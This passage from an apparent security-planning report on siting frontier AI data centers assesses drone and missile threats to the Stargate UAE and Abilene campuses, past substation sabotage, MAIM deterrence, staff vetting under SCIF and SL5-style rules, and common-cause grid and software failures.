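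A nearby military target raises the risk to a data center. A weapon or its debris may hit the data center by mistake, mostly within a few kilometers of the target. An enemy already flying drones toward the area could also easily add the data center as a target. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been a target in the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Stargate Abilene is near Dyess Air Force Base. Being close to the base helps with CFIUS reviews of nearby land purchases but could be a drawback in a war with Russia or China.

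Having military customers can also make a data center a target, though the attacker's beliefs about who uses it may matter more than the truth. A developer that keeps military work out of one building can't easily convince an enemy that it has done so, especially if its cloud company is known to do such work elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for example, share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In late March, the Revolutionary Guard listed 18 companies as possible targets, including American technology firms and G42, the Emirati company that leads the UAE campus. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament extended the threat to anyone who gives such companies land, energy or money.

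The last factor is whether the attacker can find the site. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that data centers have an address that a drone can hit. The exact location of Stargate UAE wasn't public, but in April Iran released a video with a map showing it, and two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters.

| Factor | Stargate UAE | Stargate Abilene |
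|---|---|---|
| Range | About 250 km from Iran | Thousands of kilometers from any hostile state's territory |
| Air defense | National defenses, with site defenses under consideration | No publicly known defenses of its own |
| Nearby military target | Al Dhafra, which Iran has attacked | Dyess, which no enemy has attacked |
| Military customers | Oracle, a partner, has the Pentagon contract | The same |
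| Identifiable | Yes | Yes, in satellite images and news reports |

The two sites score about the same on the last two factors, so most of the difference in their exposure comes from range and the war in a neighboring country.

Hardening can reduce the damage from an attack. The UAE is considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country, putting some buildings underground and adding interceptors, jammers and blast-resistant concrete. Dispersal makes each site less valuable as a target, but a training run that needs a gigawatt in one place limits how far the campus can be spread out. Burying the halls also gives only limited protection, because a 1-gigawatt data center has to release about a gigawatt of heat outdoors. An attacker could hit the cooling units or transformers instead of the chips.

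Insurance may not cover the remaining risk. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war. EnterpriseAM also reports that insurance costs in the Gulf have risen sharply. A developer should get the war exclusion in writing before comparing sites, because a cheap policy may not cover the largest loss.

### Sabotage without a war

A few people can cut power to a site far from any front line, with rifles or by setting a fire. Each of the three successful attacks below hit equipment that a data center needs, though none was on a data center.

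| Attack | What the attackers did | Outage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Cut fiber cables, then shot 17 transformers from outside the fence | No major outage, because the utility rerouted power | 27 days |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Shot equipment at two substations | About 45,000 customers, some for four days | About four days to restore service |
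| Southwest Berlin, January 2026 | Burned cables on a bridge beside a power plant | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, some for four days | About four days to restore service |
| Ashburn, Virginia, 2021 (plot) | Tried to buy explosives to bomb an Amazon data center | None | None |

The length of the outage depended more on whether the utility had another route for power than on how much equipment the attackers damaged. The Metcalf attack knocked out 17 transformers but did not cause a blackout. In Berlin, a fire at a single bridge cut power because so many cables crossed the canal there. A campus with two power feeds can lose both in the same way if they share a crossing.

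If a campus like Stargate Abilene depended on one substation and had no other source of power, a four-day outage would waste about $68 million, and a 27-day repair like the one at Metcalf would waste about $460 million. The Metcalf repair was quick because workers could fix or replace the damaged parts. A campus that had to order a new transformer might wait two years or more.

Guards at the main gate would not have stopped any of these attacks. The Metcalf gunmen never entered the substation, and the Berlin arsonists attacked a bridge that most affected customers had probably never thought about. Walls that block bullets and hide the transformers, and sensors that detect gunfire, would help more against rifles. After Metcalf, US regulators required utilities to protect substations whose loss could destabilize the wider grid. A substation that serves a single campus may fall outside that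 rule, so the developer should find out who will pay to protect it.

In the Virginia case, a Texan named Seth Pendley wanted to destroy much of the internet and believed that the data center served the FBI and CIA. A member of the public reported his posts on a militia website, and he later tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI employee. He got ten years in prison. The case is little evidence of how well the building would have withstood a bomb. But Pendley, like Iran, chose an Amazon data center partly because he thought it did government work, and a developer can't control such beliefs through security at the site.

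### Sabotage between rival powers and the case for remote sites

A rival state might also attack a training campus to stop the model being trained there. This argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In the paper's scenario, a country is close to building an AI far more capable than people. Its rivals fear that the country will use the AI to dominate them or will lose control of it. Either outcome would be disastrous for them, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project first. The leading country expects this and holds back.

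Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks and escalate to physical strikes on data centers or their power supply. They recommend building large AI data centers far from large cities, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with many missile silos, so that a strike wouldn't kill people living nearby.

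This recommendation protects people nearby more than it protects the data center. A remote campus may be a more tempting target, because an attacker would kill fewer civilians and face less outrage. Hendrycks and his coauthors would probably accept this, since their scheme depends on rivals being able to make a credible threat without starting a wider war, but the campus's owner has no such reason to accept it.

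Humanitarian concerns are still a good reason to choose remote sites. The laws of war require governments to avoid, where feasible, putting military targets in or near crowded areas, and a state might regard a frontier training campus as a military target. But distance protects only the people who would otherwise be near the explosion. If the site also runs AI services for hospitals or banks, its loss would harm their patients and customers wherever it was. The humanitarian case is therefore stronger for sites that train models than for sites that run them for users.

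Critics doubt that MAIM would work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that deterrence needs red lines that both sides understand and can observe, which MAIM doesn't yet have. A rival can see a campus from space but not what its chips are training. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear red lines, and that governments can make them clearer by talking to each other.

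Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. A developer with a saved checkpoint elsewhere could resume the run after a strike if it had enough chips. A supporter of MAIM could reply that a delay of several months may be enough, and that the attacker can strike again, as happened in Bahrain. This reply is more convincing if only one or two campuses in the world could handle the run than if a dozen could.

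The most serious objection to planning for military strikes is that bombing a data center in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. A cyberattack would be safer for a rival, and a building's location matters much less against one. Iran's strikes in the Gulf are weak evidence about whether a state would start a conflict to stop a training run, because Iran was already at war and hit ordinary cloud facilities. A developer might therefore score a site somewhat higher for being away from homes, without assuming that a strike is likely.

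### Building abroad

Brookings' paper of August 3, 2026, is the most direct recent account of the risks of building frontier AI data centers overseas. It describes four: theft or sabotage, foreign legal powers, dependence on the host government, and physical attack. A host might use its control over expensive data centers as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States might have to promise to defend them. Physical attack differs from the other risks because no agreement with the host can guarantee a building's safety. Brookings considers which kinds of work can go in which countries, and under what conditions, rather than concluding that American companies should build only in the United States.

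The paper is a plan for further research, so it doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are. Google's charitable arm funded the project, but Google builds data centers both in the US and abroad, so it isn't obvious which conclusion would benefit the company.

One reason to build in allied countries is that power shortages and local opposition can delay projects in the United States. In a June report, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued for building computing capacity with other democracies. The report's web version (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) suggests that allies could speed up approvals for each other's investments and do joint research on AI security. A foreign site can also let a company keep operating if its American sites fail at the same time.

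Support for allied sites doesn't necessarily extend to the Gulf. Winter-Levy opposed American AI data centers in the Middle East before the war, and told EnterpriseAM that data centers are "soft targets" and that hardening them is expensive. CNAS (2025), another US think tank, recommended continuing the Gulf partnerships with security safeguards, but did so before the strikes.

Companies have mostly kept building. EnterpriseAM reports no broad halt to more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf, and Microsoft announced over $10 billion of technology investment there in September. This is some evidence that the region's cheap energy and access to capital still outweigh the danger for these companies. It is weaker evidence about new projects, because a half-finished campus is costly to abandon. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had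 become more cautious about further investment. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hadn't signed its lease in the UAE.

Brookings' argument about physical attack is convincing for the Gulf but doesn't apply equally to every foreign country. Canada and Australia are far from hostile drones and shorter-range missiles, while Japan and Finland are within reach of them. Even in Canada, data centers would still face the risks of foreign legal powers and dependence on the host country. Brookings also notes that the United States already has one of the world's fastest times to power, which weakens the argument that developers have to build abroad.

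A developer could reasonably reject any training site within range of the drones or shorter-range missiles of a state that has threatened such facilities. A site that serves models to the public might be acceptable in the same place if it holds only models that don't need SL5 protection and customers can switch to another region within hours.

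## Staffing and vetting in the local labor market

Even at a site far from any hostile state, the developer has to admit thousands of workers, first to build the campus and then to run it. A foreign intelligence service can try to get its own people hired or recruit someone who already works there. The location affects who applies and how thoroughly the developer can vet them.

### Three workforces at Abilene

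Published headcounts for Stargate Abilene differ. Oracle says the project created 9,000 construction jobs and will create 1,000 long-term ones, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). The developer, Crusoe, has counted more than 5,600 construction workers on site each day. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) cites Oracle's figure of about 8,000 people who worked 20 million hours. That averages 2,500 hours each, or about 42 weeks at the 60 hours a week one electrician there said he worked.

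Estimates of the permanent staff vary even more. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57 jobs, while the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) gave an estimate of 400 for the first eight buildings. Oracle's figure of 1,000 may include contractors or later buildings. Permanent staff include technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. Data Center Dynamics also found Oracle advertising for a physical security manager.

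Nobody has published a count of visiting contractors at Abilene. At a smaller data center in Virginia, TMJ4 reports that 130 employees of the operator, Vantage, share the building with about 300 people who work for customers and vendors. Some of those 300 probably work there permanently, so the figure is only a rough guide.

| Workforce | What they can reach | When tampering is hardest to find later |
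|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | Walls, floors, ducts and cable routes | Just before concrete or wallboard covers the work |
| Permanent staff | Running machines, spare parts, keys and alarm systems | During routine repairs, when a swapped part looks normal |
| Visiting contractors | The system they service, such as cooling or power | During an urgent repair or software update that nobody else on site understands |

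Construction is probably the most worrying period, because the owner can later take apart a suspicious server but can't open every wall. The Soviets exploited this when they hid listening devices in the concrete of the US embassy in Moscow.

It is also when the developer knows least about the people on site. Chow describes a web of contractors and subcontractors at Abilene, and accident reports that mention rushed work. One anonymous electrician alleged that the site had undocumented workers who were too scared to speak out about anything. Crusoe replied that it hires only people authorized to work in the United States. The claim comes from one person, but a developer should take the possibility seriously. A background check on a false name reveals nothing about the person using it, and frightened workers are unlikely to report a stranger opening a cable duct.

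### How the US government builds secure rooms

The US government's rules for building SCIFs, its rooms for the most sensitive intelligence, are much stricter abroad than at home. The table combines two ODNI documents, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) and the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*. The overseas column covers sites that don't come under an embassy.

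| | Inside the United States | Overseas |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | US companies using citizens or permanent residents, with extra safeguards for anyone who isn't a citizen | US companies and citizens, with exceptions on military sites |
| Who closes up the walls | Workers don't generally need a clearance | Workers with a Secret clearance, or Top Secret where the technical threat is higher |
| Construction surveillance technicians | Not required | Required unless the contractors have Top Secret clearances |
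| Cleared American guards | If the approving official thinks the threat justifies them | They control the entrances, search vehicles and screen uncleared workers |

Construction surveillance technicians, who know both building work and spying methods, watch uncleared workers for hidden devices. Some domestic projects use them too. For example, IDS International's *Construction Surveillance Technician (CST)* advertises such jobs at sensitive sites in Colorado.

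An AI developer would struggle to apply the overseas rules to a whole campus. If one technician could watch 20 workers, Abilene's 5,600 workers would require 280 technicians with Top Secret clearances, which a private company can't grant. A more realistic plan would use ordinary workers who have passed background checks for the outer structure, and a small vetted crew inside the Red Zones (the enclosures for protected machines) from the moment the walls close. The overseas rules similarly let uncleared workers install the main utilities under surveillance but require cleared workers for the finish work.

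The developer should set these rules before hiring a builder, as SCIF projects do. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026) says a SCIF's construction security plan covers the workers, the neighboring spaces, the shipping and storage of materials, and who may see the drawings. Overseas, the site security manager also keeps a permanent list of everyone who worked on the project, so investigators can at least see who was there if someone finds a device in a wall years later.

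Large campuses often open in stages, so builders may work beside halls that already hold model weights. Under SCIF rules, builders who enter a working facility need clearances or cleared escorts, but the escort rule may be looser if a barrier separates them from the secure area. Such a barrier is easier to maintain on a site with room for separate construction gates and roads.

### The SL5 draft's five levels

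The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels based on its access to the protected models and critical systems. Employees at all levels fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form for US security clearance applicants. The company checks their answers using sources that private employers can lawfully consult.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
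| 3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also give notice of travel, with interviews of the employee and references |
| 5 | Also accept intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving the company |

Rescreening becomes more frequent at higher levels, from every 18 months at level 1 to every 13 months at level 5.

Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including level 4 staff, needs a continuous level 5 escort, and the company must log what they do. An electrician who never touches a model therefore needs either the highest level or an escort. Level 5 could become one of the largest groups at a data center as a result, although the draft describes it as the level for custodians of model weights.

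### How many people the town must supply

A post that somebody must fill around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Employees on 40-hour weeks could cover it with 4.2 people, but holidays, sickness and training bring this to about five. The number of applicants needed is therefore

$$\text{applicants} = \frac{5 \times \text{posts}}{\text{share who pass}}$$

Suppose a campus has 40 posts for guards, technicians and escorts, and needs 200 people to staff them. If one applicant in four has the skills, passes the checks and accepts the job, the town must supply 800 applicants. The developer would need 400 applicants if half met all three conditions, and 2,000 if one in ten did. These rates are assumptions, and a developer should replace them with rates from its own hiring records.

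Abilene has roughly 130,000 residents, so 800 applicants would be about 0.6 percent of the population. In a town of 5,000 they would be 16 percent, which is impossible in practice because many residents are children, are retired or lack the right skills. The 57 jobs originally guaranteed to Abilene would be enough to staff only 11 posts around the clock.

Hiring continues after the site opens. If a fifth of the 200 staff leave each year, the developer needs 40 replacements and, at four applicants per hire, 160 new applicants. It must also rescreen about 185 people a year if all 200 are at level 5.

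Escorts could add much more to the total. If a chip upgrade brings in 300 contractors at once and each escort can watch three of them, the campus needs 100 escorts per shift. The staff at the 40 regular posts couldn't fill that need even if they all stopped their normal work. A developer could spread the upgrade over several months or bring in vetted staff from another site, if it has one.

### What changes from town to town

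Nearby employers can take many of the people who pass vetting. Oracle and OpenAI have a second Stargate campus under construction 20 km from the first, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). Crusoe (2026) expects hundreds more permanent jobs at the expansion next to the original site. If three campuses each needed 200 people and used the same checks, the area would have to supply 2,400 applicants, because somebody who failed at one campus would probably fail at the others. The two Stargate campuses could share some vetted staff, but one disloyal employee might then have access to both.

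La Nación's *Finaliza en agosto* says the second campus, which Vantage is building, needs more than 5,000 skilled workers to operate. That figure is more likely the size of the construction workforce, since Vantage expects about 1,000 people to work at its planned Wisconsin campus, including customers' staff.

Housing limits how many people a developer can bring in from elsewhere. Texas Public Radio reports that average rent in Abilene has risen nearly 50 percent in a year to almost $2,600 a month, and that a local university had more than 100 incoming students without a place to live. One energy construction worker said his family was earning more than ever but couldn't save anything. Background checks cover debt because a person who needs money may be easier to bribe. A data center that drives up rents could therefore make its staff more vulnerable to bribery, and the developer may need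 to build housing for them.

A government clearance shows a developer only that an applicant once passed a government check, because a private company can't read the investigator's file. The company also can't keep the clearance active without classified work. People with clearances are common around Washington, D.C., and a military base such as Dyess, on the edge of Abilene, should supply some as well.

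Traveling crews are harder to vet than residents. Crusoe says it has prioritized local hiring but has to bring in specialists from across the country. Many American criminal records are in county courthouses, so checking someone who has worked in six counties may take six searches. Local references may also have known that person for only a few months.

The law limits what an employer may do, and some of the limits depend on location:

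- Throughout the United States, an employer needs written permission to get a report from a background-check company, and most private employers can't use lie detectors to screen applicants. Without a legal or government contract requirement, an employer also generally can't reserve jobs for citizens and exclude recent permanent residents.
- In California, most employers must make a conditional job offer before asking about criminal history. In New York, they must tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring.
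- For most jobs in Britain, an employer can see only "unspent" convictions, which excludes many older ones.
- In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, where there is one, before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

A developer that wants level 5 staff in Germany should find out before buying land whether employees would accept intensive monitoring.

### A small town or a technology hub

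In a small town, residents may notice a stranger who asks about shift times at the campus. People are more anonymous in a technology hub, where engineers regularly change employers and meet people from rival companies. But employers in a hub can replace a dismissed technician much more quickly. In a small town, a manager who knows a replacement will take six months may be tempted to keep someone whose behavior is worrying.

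The small town's advantage is weakest during construction. La Nación describes two trailer parks for data center workers near Abilene, one with 945 spaces and the other with about 2,300. One more stranger would hardly stand out among thousands of new arrivals. Construction is also when tampering is easiest to hide in the building.

Close relationships can also weaken the two-person rule, since cousins or old school friends may be reluctant to report each other. Random pairing helps, but only partly. Suppose two of the 200 staff secretly work for the same intelligence service, and the 40 posts are filled by 20 pairs on each of three daily shifts. Any given pair has a 1 in 19,900 chance of being the two spies. But the campus has 21,900 pairings a year, so the two would work together about once a year on average. The campus would still need cameras and a separate team to check the work.

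A remote site suits a training campus better if the developer can run the campus with few people and house some of them itself. A campus that needs hundreds of specialists or frequent visits from outside contractors is better suited to a larger city.

### What vetting can and cannot detect

A background check can find a false degree, a criminal record, large debts or an undisclosed business. It is much less likely to identify an agent with a clean history, and it can't show whether someone will later decide to steal. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Google engineer Linwei Ding with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centers. They said Google hired him in 2019 and he began copying files in 2022, so even a perfect check at hiring might have found nothing.

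Monitoring has a better chance of catching people who change after they are hired. According to the NIST guidance that the SL5 draft builds on, there is compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible problems at work, such as continuing resentment or conflicts with colleagues. But many resentful employees never steal anything, and a disciplined spy may get along well with colleagues. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China. The draft's entry controls, which combine interlocking doors with more than one proof of identity, would make this harder.

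Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5 without government help. They suggest developers may need classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Government investigators can consult intelligence files that a company can't see. When the government lets foreign citizens work on an overseas SCIF, for example, it checks their names against CIA records. An applicant who lies on the government's SF-86 also commits a federal crime, but may only lose the job for lying on a private copy.

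Those are good reasons to seek government help, but that help wouldn't solve the whole problem. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie detector tests while spying for Moscow. A developer should also reduce the number of people it has to trust. If better automation and a simpler layout cut the 40 posts to 20, the campus would need 100 vetted people instead of 200, and the town would need to supply 400 applicants instead of 800.

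## Limiting dependence on one region

A developer can choose each site carefully and still lose several at once if the sites share a power grid, gas pipeline or software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An assessor can find the likely causes only by looking at all of the developer's sites together. A government concerned about national AI capacity has to look at all the large sites in the country together.

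### Where AI computing is

Virginia leads the United States in data centers of all kinds, but Texas has more of the large AI sites. In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 large AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The table's figures for all data centers come from Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*, which draws on a commercial directory.

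| Measure | Virginia | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centers, November 2026 | 7 of 99 | 15 of 99 |
| Operating data centers of all kinds, February 2026 | 398 | 296 |
| Planned data centers of all kinds, February 2026 | 287 | 170 |

Capacity is a better measure than these counts, which weigh a small building and a gigawatt campus equally. According to Oladimeji's *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity* (2026), Northern Virginia has 11 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity (the capacity of the biggest cloud and internet companies' data centers), and Beijing is second with 6 percent. Texas is catching up, with its hyperscale capacity growing 71 percent in a year, compared with 36 percent worldwide, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026).

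AI capacity is also concentrated in a few very large campuses. The five largest that Epoch AI tracks are in Memphis (1,246 megawatts), New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037), Abilene (824), central Ohio (676) and Atlanta (636). Together they have 28 percent of the capacity it tracks, and none is in Virginia.

These figures are incomplete. In September, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally leaves out US sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts, so it may miss many small serving sites in Virginia. The figures also change quickly. The estimate for Memphis rose by 300 megawatts during November.

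State borders and site counts can make a developer's data centers look more spread out than they are. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, so the two Stargate campuses near Abilene, 20 km apart, count separately even though one ice storm could affect both. The same company, PJM, runs the grid in both Virginia and Ohio.

### Why data centers cluster

The first data centers came to Northern Virginia because it had a lot of fiber-optic cable in the early days of the internet. The area also had skilled technology workers and fairly cheap electricity, according to an article from the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. Virginia later added a sales tax exemption for companies that invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption is valuable because companies have to keep replacing their equipment.

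Each new data center then made the area more attractive for the next one. Carriers laid more fiber, utilities built more substations, and technicians could change jobs without moving. Companies that constantly exchange data also kept their sites close together to reduce latency. JLARC found that 80 percent of Virginia's data center industry was in three localities, and that Loudoun County alone had about half.

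Developers can build training sites outside the old hubs, but the sites still need power and benefit from tax breaks, so new hubs are forming. The Dallas Express article *Texas Set to Become World's Largest Data Center Hub by 2030* cites figures from the real estate company JLL showing that 64 percent of the capacity under construction in North America is outside the established markets, and nearly a fifth is in Texas.

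Most of Texas has its own grid, with limited connections to the rest of the country. A developer that leaves Virginia and builds three campuses on the Texas grid still depends on one region. El Paso is an exception. It is on the western grid and largely escaped the blackouts of February 2021. It is also among the places getting gigawatt-scale campuses, according to Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland*.

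### How data centers in Virginia left the grid together

On July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a power line in Northern Virginia. Within 82 seconds, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the incident.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, so the local voltage dropped six times, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Each drop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The utility's equipment disconnected no customers, but the data centers' own controls moved them to backup power.

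Most of the load disconnected because some data centers count voltage drops. After a set number, typically three in one minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until staff reconnect them by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at that point and didn't return for hours.

The sudden loss of demand pushed up the grid's voltage and frequency, though not to dangerous levels. The data centers reacted together partly because they had similar equipment. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that many sites disconnected at once because the industry copied designs from campus to campus.

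On July 22, 2026, another line fault in Northern Virginia caused a much larger drop in load, about 3,800 megawatts. PJM says a first group of data centers disconnected 2,970 megawatts. This raised the voltage, and a second group then disconnected another 1,099 megawatts. The two figures add up to more than 3,800, perhaps because some load had already returned.

The second group matters for choosing a site because it shows that a data center can lose grid power as a result of how its neighbors react. A developer can adjust its own equipment to tolerate brief faults but has no control over its neighbors' equipment, and the risk is higher in a dense cluster. Data centers use over 20 percent of Virginia's electricity, the highest share of any state, according to the industry site Energy Central.

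Placing sites far apart helps, but a disturbance can still reach distant sites on the same grid. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that the frequency spike in July 2026 appeared across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains.

None of this necessarily interrupted service for the data centers' customers, since backup systems are there to keep the computers running. A regional blackout lasting days would be more serious, because hundreds of data centers would need diesel deliveries at the same time.

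Binding rules for data centers are still being developed. In May 2026, NERC ordered seven actions to reduce the danger, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), but the order applies to companies NERC regulates, which don't yet include data centers. Federal regulators have told NERC to file the first mandatory standards for data centers by December 31, 2026. PJM doesn't expect requirements for staying connected during brief faults until 2027. Until then, a developer should ask the utility how much nearby load has disconnected in past faults and whether it has studied a larger disconnection.

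### A software fault at Amazon and a fire in South Korea

Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region failed for about 14.5 hours on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that maintains the internet addresses of a widely used database. For safety, AWS ran three copies of a program that updates those addresses, each in a different availability zone. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the database with no addresses.

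Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers had a backlog it couldn't clear, and engineers had no established procedure for fixing it. Customers had trouble starting new servers until the afternoon.

Faulty automation caused this failure, not Northern Virginia's power, weather or neighbors. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix it, so the same thing could presumably have happened in another region. But some services in other regions depended on Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used one data analysis service couldn't run queries with a common type of login, because checking it required a system in Northern Virginia. A developer with sites in three states could have the same weakness if all three rely on one login system.

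A fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, did most of its damage because so many systems were in one building. It started on September 26, 2025, when a lithium battery exploded while workers were replacing backup power equipment. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and disabled hundreds of government systems. The national system for reporting infectious diseases didn't return to service until October 28.

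Only 28 of the 647 systems at the center had a standby server ready to take over, and none of the 96 systems that the fire destroyed had one, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reports that 95 of those 96 had backups, which preserve data but don't keep a service running. The other, a file store for government officials, had no backup and lost 858 terabytes.

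A developer that keeps a checkpoint in another state but has no spare chips would be in much the same position as those 95 systems. It would still have its model but would have to find somewhere to run it.

### More sites protect service but expose the weights

Suppose a developer has three sites, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a month-long outage. If the outages are independent, the chance that all three sites have one in the same year is

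$$0.02^3 = 0.000008 = 0.0008\%$$

If three sites each have a 2 percent yearly chance of an outage and fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in 125,000, and the outages would usually be in different months. Suppose instead that a quarter of each site's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a failure of the grid that supplies all three, with a 0.5 percent yearly chance. Extending the formula for two power feeds in one corridor to three sites gives a chance of losing all three of about 0.5 percent, more than 600 times the independent figure. The shared cause would also take out all the sites at once, so none could cover for the others.

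Expected idle time is the same in both cases, because each site still has a 2 percent chance of an outage. A developer that cares only about the cost of idle chips could therefore ignore the shared cause, but it matters when losing every site is much worse than losing one, as it is for a company with customers to serve.

Keeping the weights at more sites, however, raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs to succeed at only one. If three sites hold the weights and each has an independent 1 percent yearly risk of theft, the chance of theft from at least one is about 3 percent a year.

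| Sites holding the weights | All sites have an outage, if independent | All sites have an outage, with a 0.5% shared cause | Theft from at least one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.52% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.50% | 2.97% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 0.50% | 4.90% |

With the shared cause included, the second site provides nearly all the protection against outages. The third reduces the chance of a total outage by only 0.02 percentage points but raises the theft risk by almost one percentage point. If protection against outages were its only benefit, the third copy would be worth having only if a total outage did about 44 times as much harm as a theft, which is hard to believe for the weights of a frontier model.

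The theft risks at the three sites may not be fully independent. If one stolen password gave access to all three, the total risk would be closer to 1 percent than 3. But each new site needs its own guards, technicians and contractors, so the developer must trust more people.

A developer can reduce the conflict between resilience and security by storing an encrypted checkpoint at the second site and keeping the key somewhere else. If a thief had a 1 percent chance of getting the checkpoint and an independent 1 percent chance of getting the key, the chance of getting both would be 0.01 percent. After an outage at the first site, staff could bring the key and checkpoint together within a day or so, a short delay compared with a month-long outage.

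### Finding what the sites share

The assessor lists every site that holds the developer's weights or runs its models, including rented halls, backup stores and sites still under construction. For each site, the assessor records what it needs to operate, along with the local supplier and original source of each item, and then looks for names that appear at two or more sites.

| What to record for each site | How distant sites can share it |
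|---|---|
| Grid and grid operator | The New Carlisle and central Ohio campuses are both in PJM's area |
| Gas pipeline and gas field | Campuses in Texas and New Mexico could both burn gas from the Permian Basin |
| Fault zone, river basin and storm track | Gas pipelines to the Midwest cross the New Madrid seismic zone, so an earthquake near Memphis could affect a campus in Indiana |
| Systems for logins, internet addresses and encryption keys | AWS customers in other regions depended on a login system in Virginia |
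| Suppliers of equipment and software | In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide |
| Contractors with access | One repair company may hold passwords for the cooling systems at every site |

The next step is to estimate how often each shared item fails for longer than the sites' backups can last. A ten-second grid failure doesn't matter to a site with working batteries, but a ten-day failure could stop every site that relies on the same diesel supplier. Failures that long are rare. Sites on the same grid also don't always fail together. The blackout of August 2003 began in Ohio and affected about 50 million people, as far away as New York and Ontario, but it didn't reach Virginia, which is on the same grid.

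The estimates also help identify which shared dependency to remove first. If the 0.5 percent shared risk consists of 0.3 percentage points from a login system and 0.2 from the grid, adding a second login system would remove more of the risk than building a campus on another grid, and would probably cost far less. The second system should run different software, or at least receive updates on a different day, so that one bad update can't disable both.

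Because records alone won't reveal every shared dependency, the developer should also disconnect one site during a planned test and check whether the others still work. The test should include restarting the site, since the backlog at AWS caused problems for longer than the original fault did. The owner should repeat the test after any change of supplier, because two contractors that were separate last year may have merged.

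### What can move after a failure

Serving is fairly easy to move, because users' requests are separate from each other and any site that holds the model can answer them. The other sites need enough spare capacity, however. If a developer has $n$ equal sites and wants to survive the loss of one, it can use at most this share of its total capacity:

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

To cover the loss of one site, a developer with two equal sites has to keep half its capacity free, while a developer with five has to keep only a fifth free. More sites therefore make backup capacity cheaper, but each one adds another copy of the weights to protect. Several sites are reasonable for a public model that needs only SL3 protection. If a model needs SL5 protection, the developer may have to pay for more idle chips to keep fewer copies.

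Automatic switching can also make a shortage worse. During the October 2025 failure, AWS's systems wrongly took working equipment out of service, and some applications failed because the remaining equipment couldn't carry the load. Engineers had to turn off the automatic switching.

A training run is much harder to move. A checkpoint is quick to send, but the new site also needs enough chips, and one with half as many would take at least twice as long to finish the run. Only two of the sites that Epoch AI tracks have more than 1,000 megawatts of computing capacity, and they have different owners. Epoch AI expects five sites with more than 1,500 megawatts each by 2028, but each belongs to a different project, so a company that loses its largest campus may still have no other site of that size.

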